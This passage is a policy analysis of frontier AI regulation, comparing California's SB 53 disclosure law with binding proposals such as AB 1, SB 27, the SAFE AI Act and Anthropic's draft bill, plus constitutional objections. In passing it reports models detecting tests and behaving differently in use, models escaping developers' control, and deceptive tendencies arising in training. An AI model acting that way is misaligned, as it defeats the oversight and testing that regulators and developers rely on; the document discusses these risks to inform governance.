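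Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report, returned to the argument in November 2026 with a mostly different group. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Developers have much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what they say. The group reports that some risks have gone from hypothetical to documented within a year, citing models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California will have to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

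The argument is therefore about the order in which governments should act, and it weakens as evidence comes in. Anyone who still says in late 2026 that officials know too little to go further should be able to say what officials need to learn first. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a concrete plan for analysing companies' disclosures and basing decisions on them, partly to avoid "transparency washing", in which companies publish information instead of making real improvements. SB 53 contains only parts of such a plan, such as yearly reviews, and no clause makes developers' duties stricter if their reports are alarming.

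### Public debate about secret systems

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, disagreed about SB 1047. Less than three weeks after its veto, and still disagreeing about the bill, they published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). It starts from their shared uncertainty about how much AI would matter. Some forecasters expected it to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, and others expected something like a new species, smarter than humans.

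Ball and Kokotajlo were concerned with what the public knows as well as what officials know. The leading AI companies all said AI policy should be made democratically, but they did much of the most advanced research themselves and rarely published it. Voters cannot deliberate about a system if they don't know what the company is building. They might support "clueless laws" or do nothing when a law is needed. Ball and Kokotajlo also feared that only a few people in companies and government would know about extremely powerful systems.

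They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require.

Under the first, a developer would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, as defined by its own safety plan. To protect its trade secrets, it would not have to explain how it had achieved the capability. It could also report through a federal institute that kept the developer's name confidential. The aim was to show the public what was coming. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that earlier disclosure gives people more time to prepare. If a model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, for example, biosecurity experts need to hear about it before anyone can buy access to the model.

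Developers would also publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Users could then tell whether a strange behaviour was intentional, and researchers could collect and study the unintended cases. With more people reading the documents, someone would probably notice mistakes sooner, as happens with open-source software. Ball and Kokotajlo cared most about the democratic argument that if AI systems spread through the economy and government, people deserve to know what goals those systems are trained to pursue.

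The third measure was for developers to publish safety cases, which are arguments that their models will pursue the intended goals, or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Developers could redact sensitive material, and no regulator would have to approve the arguments. Publication was meant to let scientists and the public look for weak points and suggest improvements.

The last measure was to protect whistleblowers, because employees can help hold a company to the law and to its own promises. Ball and Kokotajlo thought that SB 1047's whistleblower protections had ended up close to ideal and suggested starting from that text.

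California has since enacted SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires frameworks and risk summaries, a limited version of the safety-case proposal. The law does not require developers to publish how they want their models to behave, or to tell the public about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. The second gap is more serious for Ball and Kokotajlo's argument, because they were worried about systems that companies build and keep to themselves.

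Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation and more likely to win wide support. Bommasani and colleagues agree that it can place little burden on companies. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, can publish facts their competitors already know with little competitive harm, and can share more sensitive material with the government in confidence. Security is a harder problem, but the risk varies by disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that an account of how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not help an attacker, while details of its monitoring system might.

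### Rules that go out of date

In a report for AEI, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Developments after the SB 1047 veto support his argument. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that much recent progress had come from letting models compute for longer while they worked on an answer, and that developers needed less computation to build a model of a given ability. The bill's fixed threshold for training computation would therefore have covered fewer of the models it was meant to cover. A compulsory safety test could have become just as outdated. Bommasani and colleagues also describe new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a model might pass the test and behave differently in use.

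A disclosure duty adapts more easily if it requires developers to describe whatever tests they currently use, although this makes their reports hard to compare. The thresholds in disclosure laws can also become outdated.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) is a developer's version of the argument. Anthropic expected that agreed safety standards would take months or years to develop and that methods of testing models would go out of date within months. It therefore thought rigid government standards would do more harm than good, and proposed disclosure as an interim step.

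The proposal covered only the largest developers. Anthropic suggested example cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each company would publish a framework for assessing and reducing risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that acted autonomously in ways their developers did not intend. It would certify that it was following the framework. It would also publish a system card when it released a model, and update the card if it substantially revised the model. A company that lied about following its framework would break the law, so an employee who exposed the lie could rely on existing whistleblower protections.

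SB 53 resembles Anthropic's proposal but differs in two important ways. Anthropic's spending test would have covered a well-funded laboratory with few sales, which California exempts from the heavier duties. But California is stricter about broken promises, because it penalises the breach itself, whereas Anthropic's proposal would have penalised lying about it.

The plan would have required little change at Anthropic, which already had a similar framework, as did Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic said a law would prevent companies from withdrawing these voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful. Such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors.

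### Why voluntary publication falls short

Companies publish some safety information that the law doesn't require. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, according to *Silent Revision* (2026). The "unravelling" argument in economics suggests the others should follow, because everyone will assume a silent company has something to hide. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

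Suppose that firms' products are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they believe a product is worth. If every firm is silent, buyers pay the average, 50, so any firm above 50 gains by proving its quality. Buyers then know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50, and pay them 25. Firms above 25 then disclose, the average falls to 12.5, and this continues until every firm with a quality above 0 has a reason to disclose, even without a law requiring it.

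The process stops early if disclosure costs money, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982. Let it cost 20. When every firm is silent, buyers still pay 50, but now only firms above 70 gain by disclosing. The remaining firms average 35, so those above 55 disclose next, and then those above 47.5. The steps get smaller and smaller as they approach a cutoff, q. A firm exactly at the cutoff keeps q − 20 if it discloses. If it stays silent, buyers know only that its quality is between 0 and q, so they pay q/2. At the cutoff the two amounts are equal:

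q − 20 = q/2

Therefore q/2 = 20, and the cutoff q is 40. A firm with a quality of 50 keeps 30 if it discloses and gets 20 if it does not, so it discloses. A firm with a quality of 30 would keep only 10 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, like every other firm below 40. If quality means safety, the least safe 40% of firms disclose nothing.

That result does not yet justify a law. Buyers pay 20 for the silent firms' products, which is what those products are worth on average. Disclosure moves money between better and worse firms, and each firm that discloses spends 20 to do so. Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, explains that the classical model therefore predicts too much voluntary disclosure. He finds exceptions, such as when silence makes buyers so pessimistic that they refuse a product they would have wanted. But the main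 case for compulsory disclosure in AI is that some of the model's assumptions do not hold for AI safety.

The model assumes that buyers pay for quality in full, but AI customers may pay little for safety because other people bear most of the harm. Suppose that buyers in the example pay only a quarter as much for each point of quality. The best firm would receive 25 for disclosing, or 5 after the cost of disclosure, compared with 12.5 for staying silent. It would therefore stay silent, as would every other firm. In this example, no firm discloses unless buyers pay for more than 40% of the value of safety. This also casts doubt on the prediction by Bommasani and colleagues that disclosure and outside verification will start a "race to the top" in safety, since such a race requires customers, insurers or courts to reward the safer company. When outsiders bear the harm, however, disclosure does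 more than transfer money, because it may help a hospital or a legislature protect people who never bought the product.

The model also assumes that firms cannot lie and that they know their own quality. Outsiders can seldom check a developer's safety claims, so a careless company can publish much the same reassuring report as a careful one. Developers also do not fully understand the risks of their own AI models. When some firms do not know their own quality, a firm with bad results can stay silent and pass for one that has no results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety results. Transformer says it was unclear during that time whether Google had tested the model for safety at all, or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

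AI resembles other industries in this respect. Dranove and Jin reviewed the evidence on disclosure, mainly from healthcare, education and finance, and found that unravelling often does not happen.

A legal duty to disclose takes away a firm's option to stay silent, and it can also restrict quiet changes to documents the firm has already published. *Silent Revision* notes that the Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. SB 53 forbids large developers to make unannounced material changes to their frameworks, and its ban on false statements makes lying riskier. But a law cannot make developers disclose what they have not found out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish could make developers less willing to examine their own practices closely, since they might have to reveal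 what they find.

### Supporters who joined AI companies or changed their view

Several people behind these proposals have worked for AI companies. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he wrote with Ball. Ball later advised the White House on AI, then served on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*. Singer and colleagues list his current affiliation as OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write *Trust but Verify*, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also helped write *Trust but Verify*, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires. Cuéllar, Ball and Chen worked on *Trust but Verify* before they took their current jobs.

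This is a reason to ask whether a supporter sees disclosure as a first step or as the most that states may require, though it does not make the argument wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the main requirements of the state laws and bar the states from regulating further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal goes beyond publication because it would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But it would stop a state such as California from using what it learns from disclosure to write stricter rules.

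Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved toward stricter regulation. In 2025 his company wanted a light law that would not slow AI's benefits. By December 2026 he was asking for a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, as Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI*. That would be a directive intended to slow development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* finds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. It therefore calls for federal rules that require adequate safety practices.

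## The case for binding directives

Many people who now want binding directives supported the disclosure laws first. Anthropic backed them as an interim step while the risks were still unclear. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risks are now clear enough to go further. He calls transparency insufficient and wants governments to require tests of the most capable models and have the power to block those models.

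The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had reached a similar view by November 2025. It called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard, because the law lacked a way to verify what companies say, a minimum standard for their plans, a means of keeping the rules current, and power to act in an emergency.

### Why publication may not be enough

ARI points out that a company could comply with SB 53 by writing that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it thinks them unimportant. A leading developer is more likely to make a serious promise and openly drop it when it becomes expensive, which SB 53 also allows. ARI preferred the original text of New York's RAISE Act, since replaced, which required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

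Publishing a warning also does not stop a company from releasing a model. ARI objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. The company must still follow its own framework, but if that framework commits it to little, officials can read about the danger but have no power to act on it.

Disclosure also needs time to work. A restaurant with a C hygiene grade in its window loses customers over several months, which pushes the owner to clean the kitchen before the next inspection. That delay is tolerable because each meal can make only a few people ill. A model that helps someone make a pandemic pathogen could do most of its damage before readers of the developer's report have persuaded anyone to act. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, it cannot recall them. Legislatures are slower still, so if Amodei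 is right about the pace of AI, officials need emergency powers before an emergency occurs.

Competition makes caution expensive. Suppose that two developers each find a dangerous flaw in a finished model, and that fixing it takes three months. If both wait, or both release at once, each earns $5 billion. If only one waits, it earns $3 billion and its rival earns $7 billion. Each flawed release causes an expected $10 billion of harm, of which the developer bears $0.5 billion through lawsuits and lost business. One developer's earnings, in billions of dollars, are then:

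| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 3 |
| Release now | 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

A developer gains $1.5 billion by releasing now rather than waiting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each earns $4.5 billion instead of the $5 billion it would have earned if both had waited. Outsiders bear the other $19 billion of expected harm. A duty to publish the flaw changes the outcome only if publication costs a developer more than $1.5 billion, for example in cancelled contracts. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a framework is far too small to change the decision. An order to fix the flaw would leave each company $0.5 billion better off, so a developer can sincerely ask for such an order even though it would not delay its release alone.

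But the order has to bind both companies. If it binds only one, that company earns $3 billion and the dangerous model still comes out. Senator Adam Schiff of California makes the same point domestically in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but says a law must require them at every company.

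By September 2026, after several models had escaped their developers' control that summer, binding directives had wide support among advocacy groups. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government set mandatory safety standards. They also asked for independent evaluations before companies put models to internal use, which a rule about public releases would not cover.

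### Aviation as a model

Amodei proposes regulating frontier models somewhat as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Because a government could misuse this power, Amodei would limit it to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

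The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft, regularly hire people to attack their systems, and promptly report safety incidents. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and would then need stricter rules. He does not want to write those rules yet.

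### The proposals, from reporting to restraint

None of the main proposals in this debate had become law by 9 December 2026. The table lists them in order, from those most like disclosure rules to those most like binding directives.

| Proposal | Strongest addition to disclosure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's federal draft | A court can block a model at the Commerce Department's request | Leaked 16 October; Anthropic plans revisions |
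| FRONTIER Act, revised | A federal regulator can block a model | Before the House, without a Republican sponsor |
| California's AB 1 | Evaluators inside companies; emergency orders | Introduced 7 December |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before any release | Introduced in the Senate 3 December |
| Newsom administration's report | State standards, shutdown orders and caps on recursive self-improvement | Recommendations of 18 November |
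| SAFE AI Act | Federal standards and limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft of 2 December, with one Republican backer |
| California's SB 27 | Limits on computing power for AI research | Introduced 7 December |

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill proposes much less than its chief executive's essay. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft that Politico obtained. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

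The word "imminent" could exclude a model whose safeguards attackers will probably defeat within a year. Critics have concentrated on other clauses, which *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they evaluate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Amodei's essay had called for the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators.

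Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also displace the state laws on frontier models and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Because the department could never set safety standards, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

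Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim credits the draft for its rules on security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to Anthropic's desire to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. A court hearing offers the protection against favouritism that Amodei wanted, but a court could also provide it by reviewing an order soon after it takes effect. That would avoid leaving a dangerous model in use during the legal dispute.

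#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would have replaced differing state rules with uniform national ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size, including model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports.

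Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-led the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, has revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the two other main bills in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator would have to decide case by case whether a model is dangerous, so developers might not know in advance what would get a model blocked.

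Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, and Congress has been slow to act on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In November 2026 his administration recommended such a requirement. Its report, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also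 cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsom had recently signed two laws that prepare for outside testing: SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

Less than three weeks later, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan turned several of these recommendations into AB 1, which would amend and rename SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the bills that endorses AB 1, reports that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to the EU's level of 10^25. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

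The heavier duties would also depend on spending instead of revenue, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). They would apply to developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state would assign evaluators to work inside each of these developers, so a company could not choose a lenient one, as it could under Anthropic's draft.

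Under AB 1, Calder, the fictional developer that trained a model in 2028, would have had to assess the model for catastrophic risk before its engineers began using it in June, with a state-assigned evaluator already on site. After the accident in Rotterdam, it would have had 24 hours to report to California instead of 15 days, or one hour instead of 24 if lives were still in imminent danger. The Office of Emergency Services could then have issued an order to contain the incident. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the office's orders could suspend a model's training, use or release.

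#### Approval and federal standards

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system for advanced models, with independent organisations as evaluators. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

Licensing changes what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless the agency objects, so an agency with too few staff would let dangerous models through. Under MONITOR, a developer needs a license first, so the same agency would delay safe models. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe will usually prefer delaying safe models to releasing dangerous ones.

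Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

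The act would cover the development of models as well as decisions about finished ones. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs to development, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three backers, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, developers would not face its standards until September 2028.

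#### Limits on AI research

California's SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker, would restrict how companies develop AI even if no test had found a particular model dangerous. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027. Both would apply to developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

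The first is a cap on the percentage of its computing power that a company may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Suppose the cap is 50%, and a company uses 600,000 of its million chips for research. It could comply by moving 100,000 of them to other work, or by buying 200,000 more chips to serve customers, since 600,000 is half of 1.2 million. A percentage cap therefore lets research grow with the rest of the business, and it favours companies with many customers over those that mainly do research.

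The second is a delay. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the company could train it, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. With a three-month delay, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year of using one model to help build the next. Customers might also get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to help build its successor.

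The Office of Emergency Services would set these limits and could require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risks. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, support it because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development. Mowshowitz supports it more reluctantly. A year earlier he would have feared that officials would apply such a law badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects it in ten years has much less reason to accept the risk of officials misapplying the law.

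Another Californian bill, SB 11, would go beyond limits and impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the state's new legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027.

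### Which standards should the law require?

The main objection to all these proposals is that nobody yet knows which standards to require. Amodei takes this problem seriously, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that even outside audits, a fairly modest requirement, raise practical difficulties that lawmakers are still learning about.

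Amodei answers that the risks are no longer hypothetical. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. That is a good reason to regulate, but it only partly settles how. An agency may know that models can break into banks without knowing which test predicts this ability or what result is safe enough. AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the decades of crash investigations that aviation inspectors can draw on.

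But many of the proposed directives do not depend on such a test. Officials can check whether a company protects its weights, can shut its model down, admits evaluators and reports incidents within a day, all without an agreed measure of danger. They can also measure the computing power that SB 27 would limit, although a cap also restricts harmless research. The objection applies mainly to rules that need a pass mark, such as MONITOR's approvals and the standards in the SAFE AI Act.

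The legislature can leave the choice of pass mark to an agency. ARI suggests letting agencies set standards based on the best practices in companies' own commitments. If two leading developers already run a demanding test for help with biological weapons, an agency could require the third to run it too. This would bring careless companies up to the level of careful ones, but would not catch a danger that the whole industry had overlooked. The agency would need the power to revise its standards as evaluators learned more, which Anthropic's draft would withhold.

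If the law leaves out the standard, the developer still makes the decision, and in the earlier example it would give up $1.5 billion by waiting. Uncertainty about standards is therefore a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker one against emergency powers, evaluators with full access, and standards that an agency can change.

### Disclosure as the base

Even the stricter proposals include disclosure requirements. AB 1 would retain SB 53's transparency requirements and add to them. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from developers. Newsom's administration wants more transparency about automated AI research and the power to cap that research.

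Regulators need this information to use their new powers. Bauer-Kahan's office says that it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, and that much of what the public knows about the recent losses of control came from companies' voluntary reports. An agency cannot order a timely shutdown if it learns of an accident only when the company chooses to report it.

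SB 27 relies on disclosure most directly. Developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risks. Without those figures, the Office of Emergency Services could not choose a sensible cap or tell when a company had exceeded it.

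## The case against special state duties on AI developers

Some critics reject the disclosure laws as well as the stricter bills. They think states should place no special duties on AI developers, because the harm comes from what people do with models and because the market for models is national. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) give one of the fullest versions of this view in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argue that the laws they oppose would hurt start-ups most. Their employer, the venture capital firm a16z, has a financial stake in the question because it invests in AI start-ups.

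### Punishing harmful uses

Perault and Ramaswamy would leave the national AI market to Congress and have each state police harmful uses within its borders, such as fraud and discrimination. If a criminal used a model to forge emails from a bank, the state would prosecute the criminal and place no duties on the developer. The same law would apply if the criminal switched models or wrote the emails by hand. Perault and Ramaswamy expect such laws to outlast rules about the technology. A child-safety law from 1998, for example, still lists fax as a way to give consent. New York's legislators had to amend the RAISE Act within months of its introduction to cover distillation, in which a developer uses one model to build another.

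In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), the physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, also accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring or medicine, but doubts that they can control the development of more capable systems. Inspectors can find the enrichment plants and rare materials that a nuclear weapons program needs, but a developer can train a model on rented computers that appear from outside to be forecasting the weather, and can copy the model in seconds. A laboratory that disliked its regulator could move abroad or release its models openly. Koonin concludes that rules which slow only Western developers would give the lead to countries with less accountability.

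This is an argument against trying to stop development, and Koonin does not extend it to disclosure. He would require laboratories operating in the United States to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and accidents, and to give a government body confidential access to those records. That body could also require the laboratories to reduce a risk, which no official can do under SB 53.

The main objection to relying on use-based law is that it acts after the harm. The threat of prison may deter fraud, but punishing someone after a pandemic does not undo the deaths. There may also be nobody to prosecute, as in Calder's fictional accident in Rotterdam, where the warehouse was using the model lawfully. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people, would arise while the developer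 was training the model. Users could seldom detect these tendencies, and might themselves be deceived.

Legislators can try to prevent harm by regulating uses of AI in advance, but this can burden far more people than a law on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans or other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Perault and Ramaswamy's approach punishes fraud without requiring a plan from every user of AI, but it does little before anyone is hurt.

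### Paperwork without a proven benefit

Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that the duties on developers would make anyone safer. The original RAISE Act and AB 1018, a Californian bill on discrimination by automated systems, called for safety protocols, evaluations, disclosures and audits, but in their view neither contained any provision that strengthened protection against harmful use. A malicious developer could comply by hiring enough people to fill in the documents. The duties might also lead an honest developer to move engineers from everyday safety problems to assessments of unlikely catastrophes, or to hold back a useful product because the law made it count the risks but not the benefits.

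Perault and Ramaswamy's description of the RAISE Act is too harsh. The original text also restricted which models developers could release, and the two themselves warn that it could keep a start-up's model off the market. Their criticism fits the amended act and SB 53 better, because both leave the choice of safeguards to the developer.

*California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a column from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar complaint about SB 53. The columnist wants government to regulate AI "as little as possible", arguing that officials cannot keep up with the engineers they oversee and end up punishing paperwork errors. (ChatGPT wrote the column's first two paragraphs, including the charge about paperwork.) The column quotes R Street's Adam Thierer, who told Congress that Europe's policy is "regulate-first" and America's is "try-first".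 It does not estimate what SB 53 costs, and the columnist concedes that most of California's AI bills that year are "manageable for the industry", but worries that many such laws will gradually stifle new ideas.

The cost argument is strongest for small companies, which may have no lawyers, and critics add that heavy rules protect large firms from new rivals. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its thresholds exempt most start-ups. The largest developers were already writing most of the required documents, so their added cost is probably small. Even a modest gain in safety could justify that cost, but the critics are right that the law's supporters still have to show one.

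### Fifty states and one market

A developer can hardly train a separate model for each state, so a strict rule in one large state can determine what people elsewhere may use. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it does not isolate the cost of a disclosure law for frontier developers.

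Perault and Ramaswamy make the complaint in constitutional terms. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that this power limits state laws even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

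The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Farmers could adopt California's standard everywhere, run a separate operation for California, or stop selling there, and they could pass at least some of the cost on to consumers. Four justices would have struck the law down, partly because of a 9.2% price increase.

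Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack the farmers' options. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot keep it out of New York even if its terms forbid use there. A developer cannot write a safety report that covers only its risks in New York. Many AI products are free, so there may be no price to raise. Some courts still object to state laws that control business conducted entirely outside the state. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it governed sales in other states.

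This argument seems weak against SB 53 and stronger against the bills that would go beyond it. A developer can publish one framework for the whole country, much as the farmers could adopt California's standard everywhere, and doing so should cost much less than rebuilding barns. A court would probably struggle to call that burden clearly excessive, even if it doubted the benefits. But if California used AB 1 to order Calder to suspend a model, customers in Texas could lose it too. SB 27 would limit how a company divides its computing power, wherever its data centers are. These measures might also have larger benefits, which a court would have to weigh against the burden.

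The count of 131 laws also overstates the differences that a frontier developer faces. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws, and their definitions and publication duties largely match. If Calder meets the shortest of the three states' deadlines and hires the auditor that Illinois requires, it can follow mostly the same procedures in all three. That could change if New York's new office adds disclosure duties or California passes AB 1, which has a lower threshold.

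### What Washington has done instead

Opponents of the state laws mostly want Congress to set one light national standard, but it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has since tried to restrain the states without a new statute, while asking companies for voluntary promises.

| Federal measure | Purpose | Whom it binds |
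|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge state AI laws and withhold some grants | Federal agencies |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Recommend a national standard to Congress | Nobody |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Let developers share models with federal evaluators | Federal agencies; developers may decline |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Set federal duties and suspend some state laws for three years | Nobody; it is a discussion draft |
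| White House accord, September 2026 | Have companies create safety teams and hire auditors | Nobody; the commitments are voluntary |

#### The order against state laws

Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.

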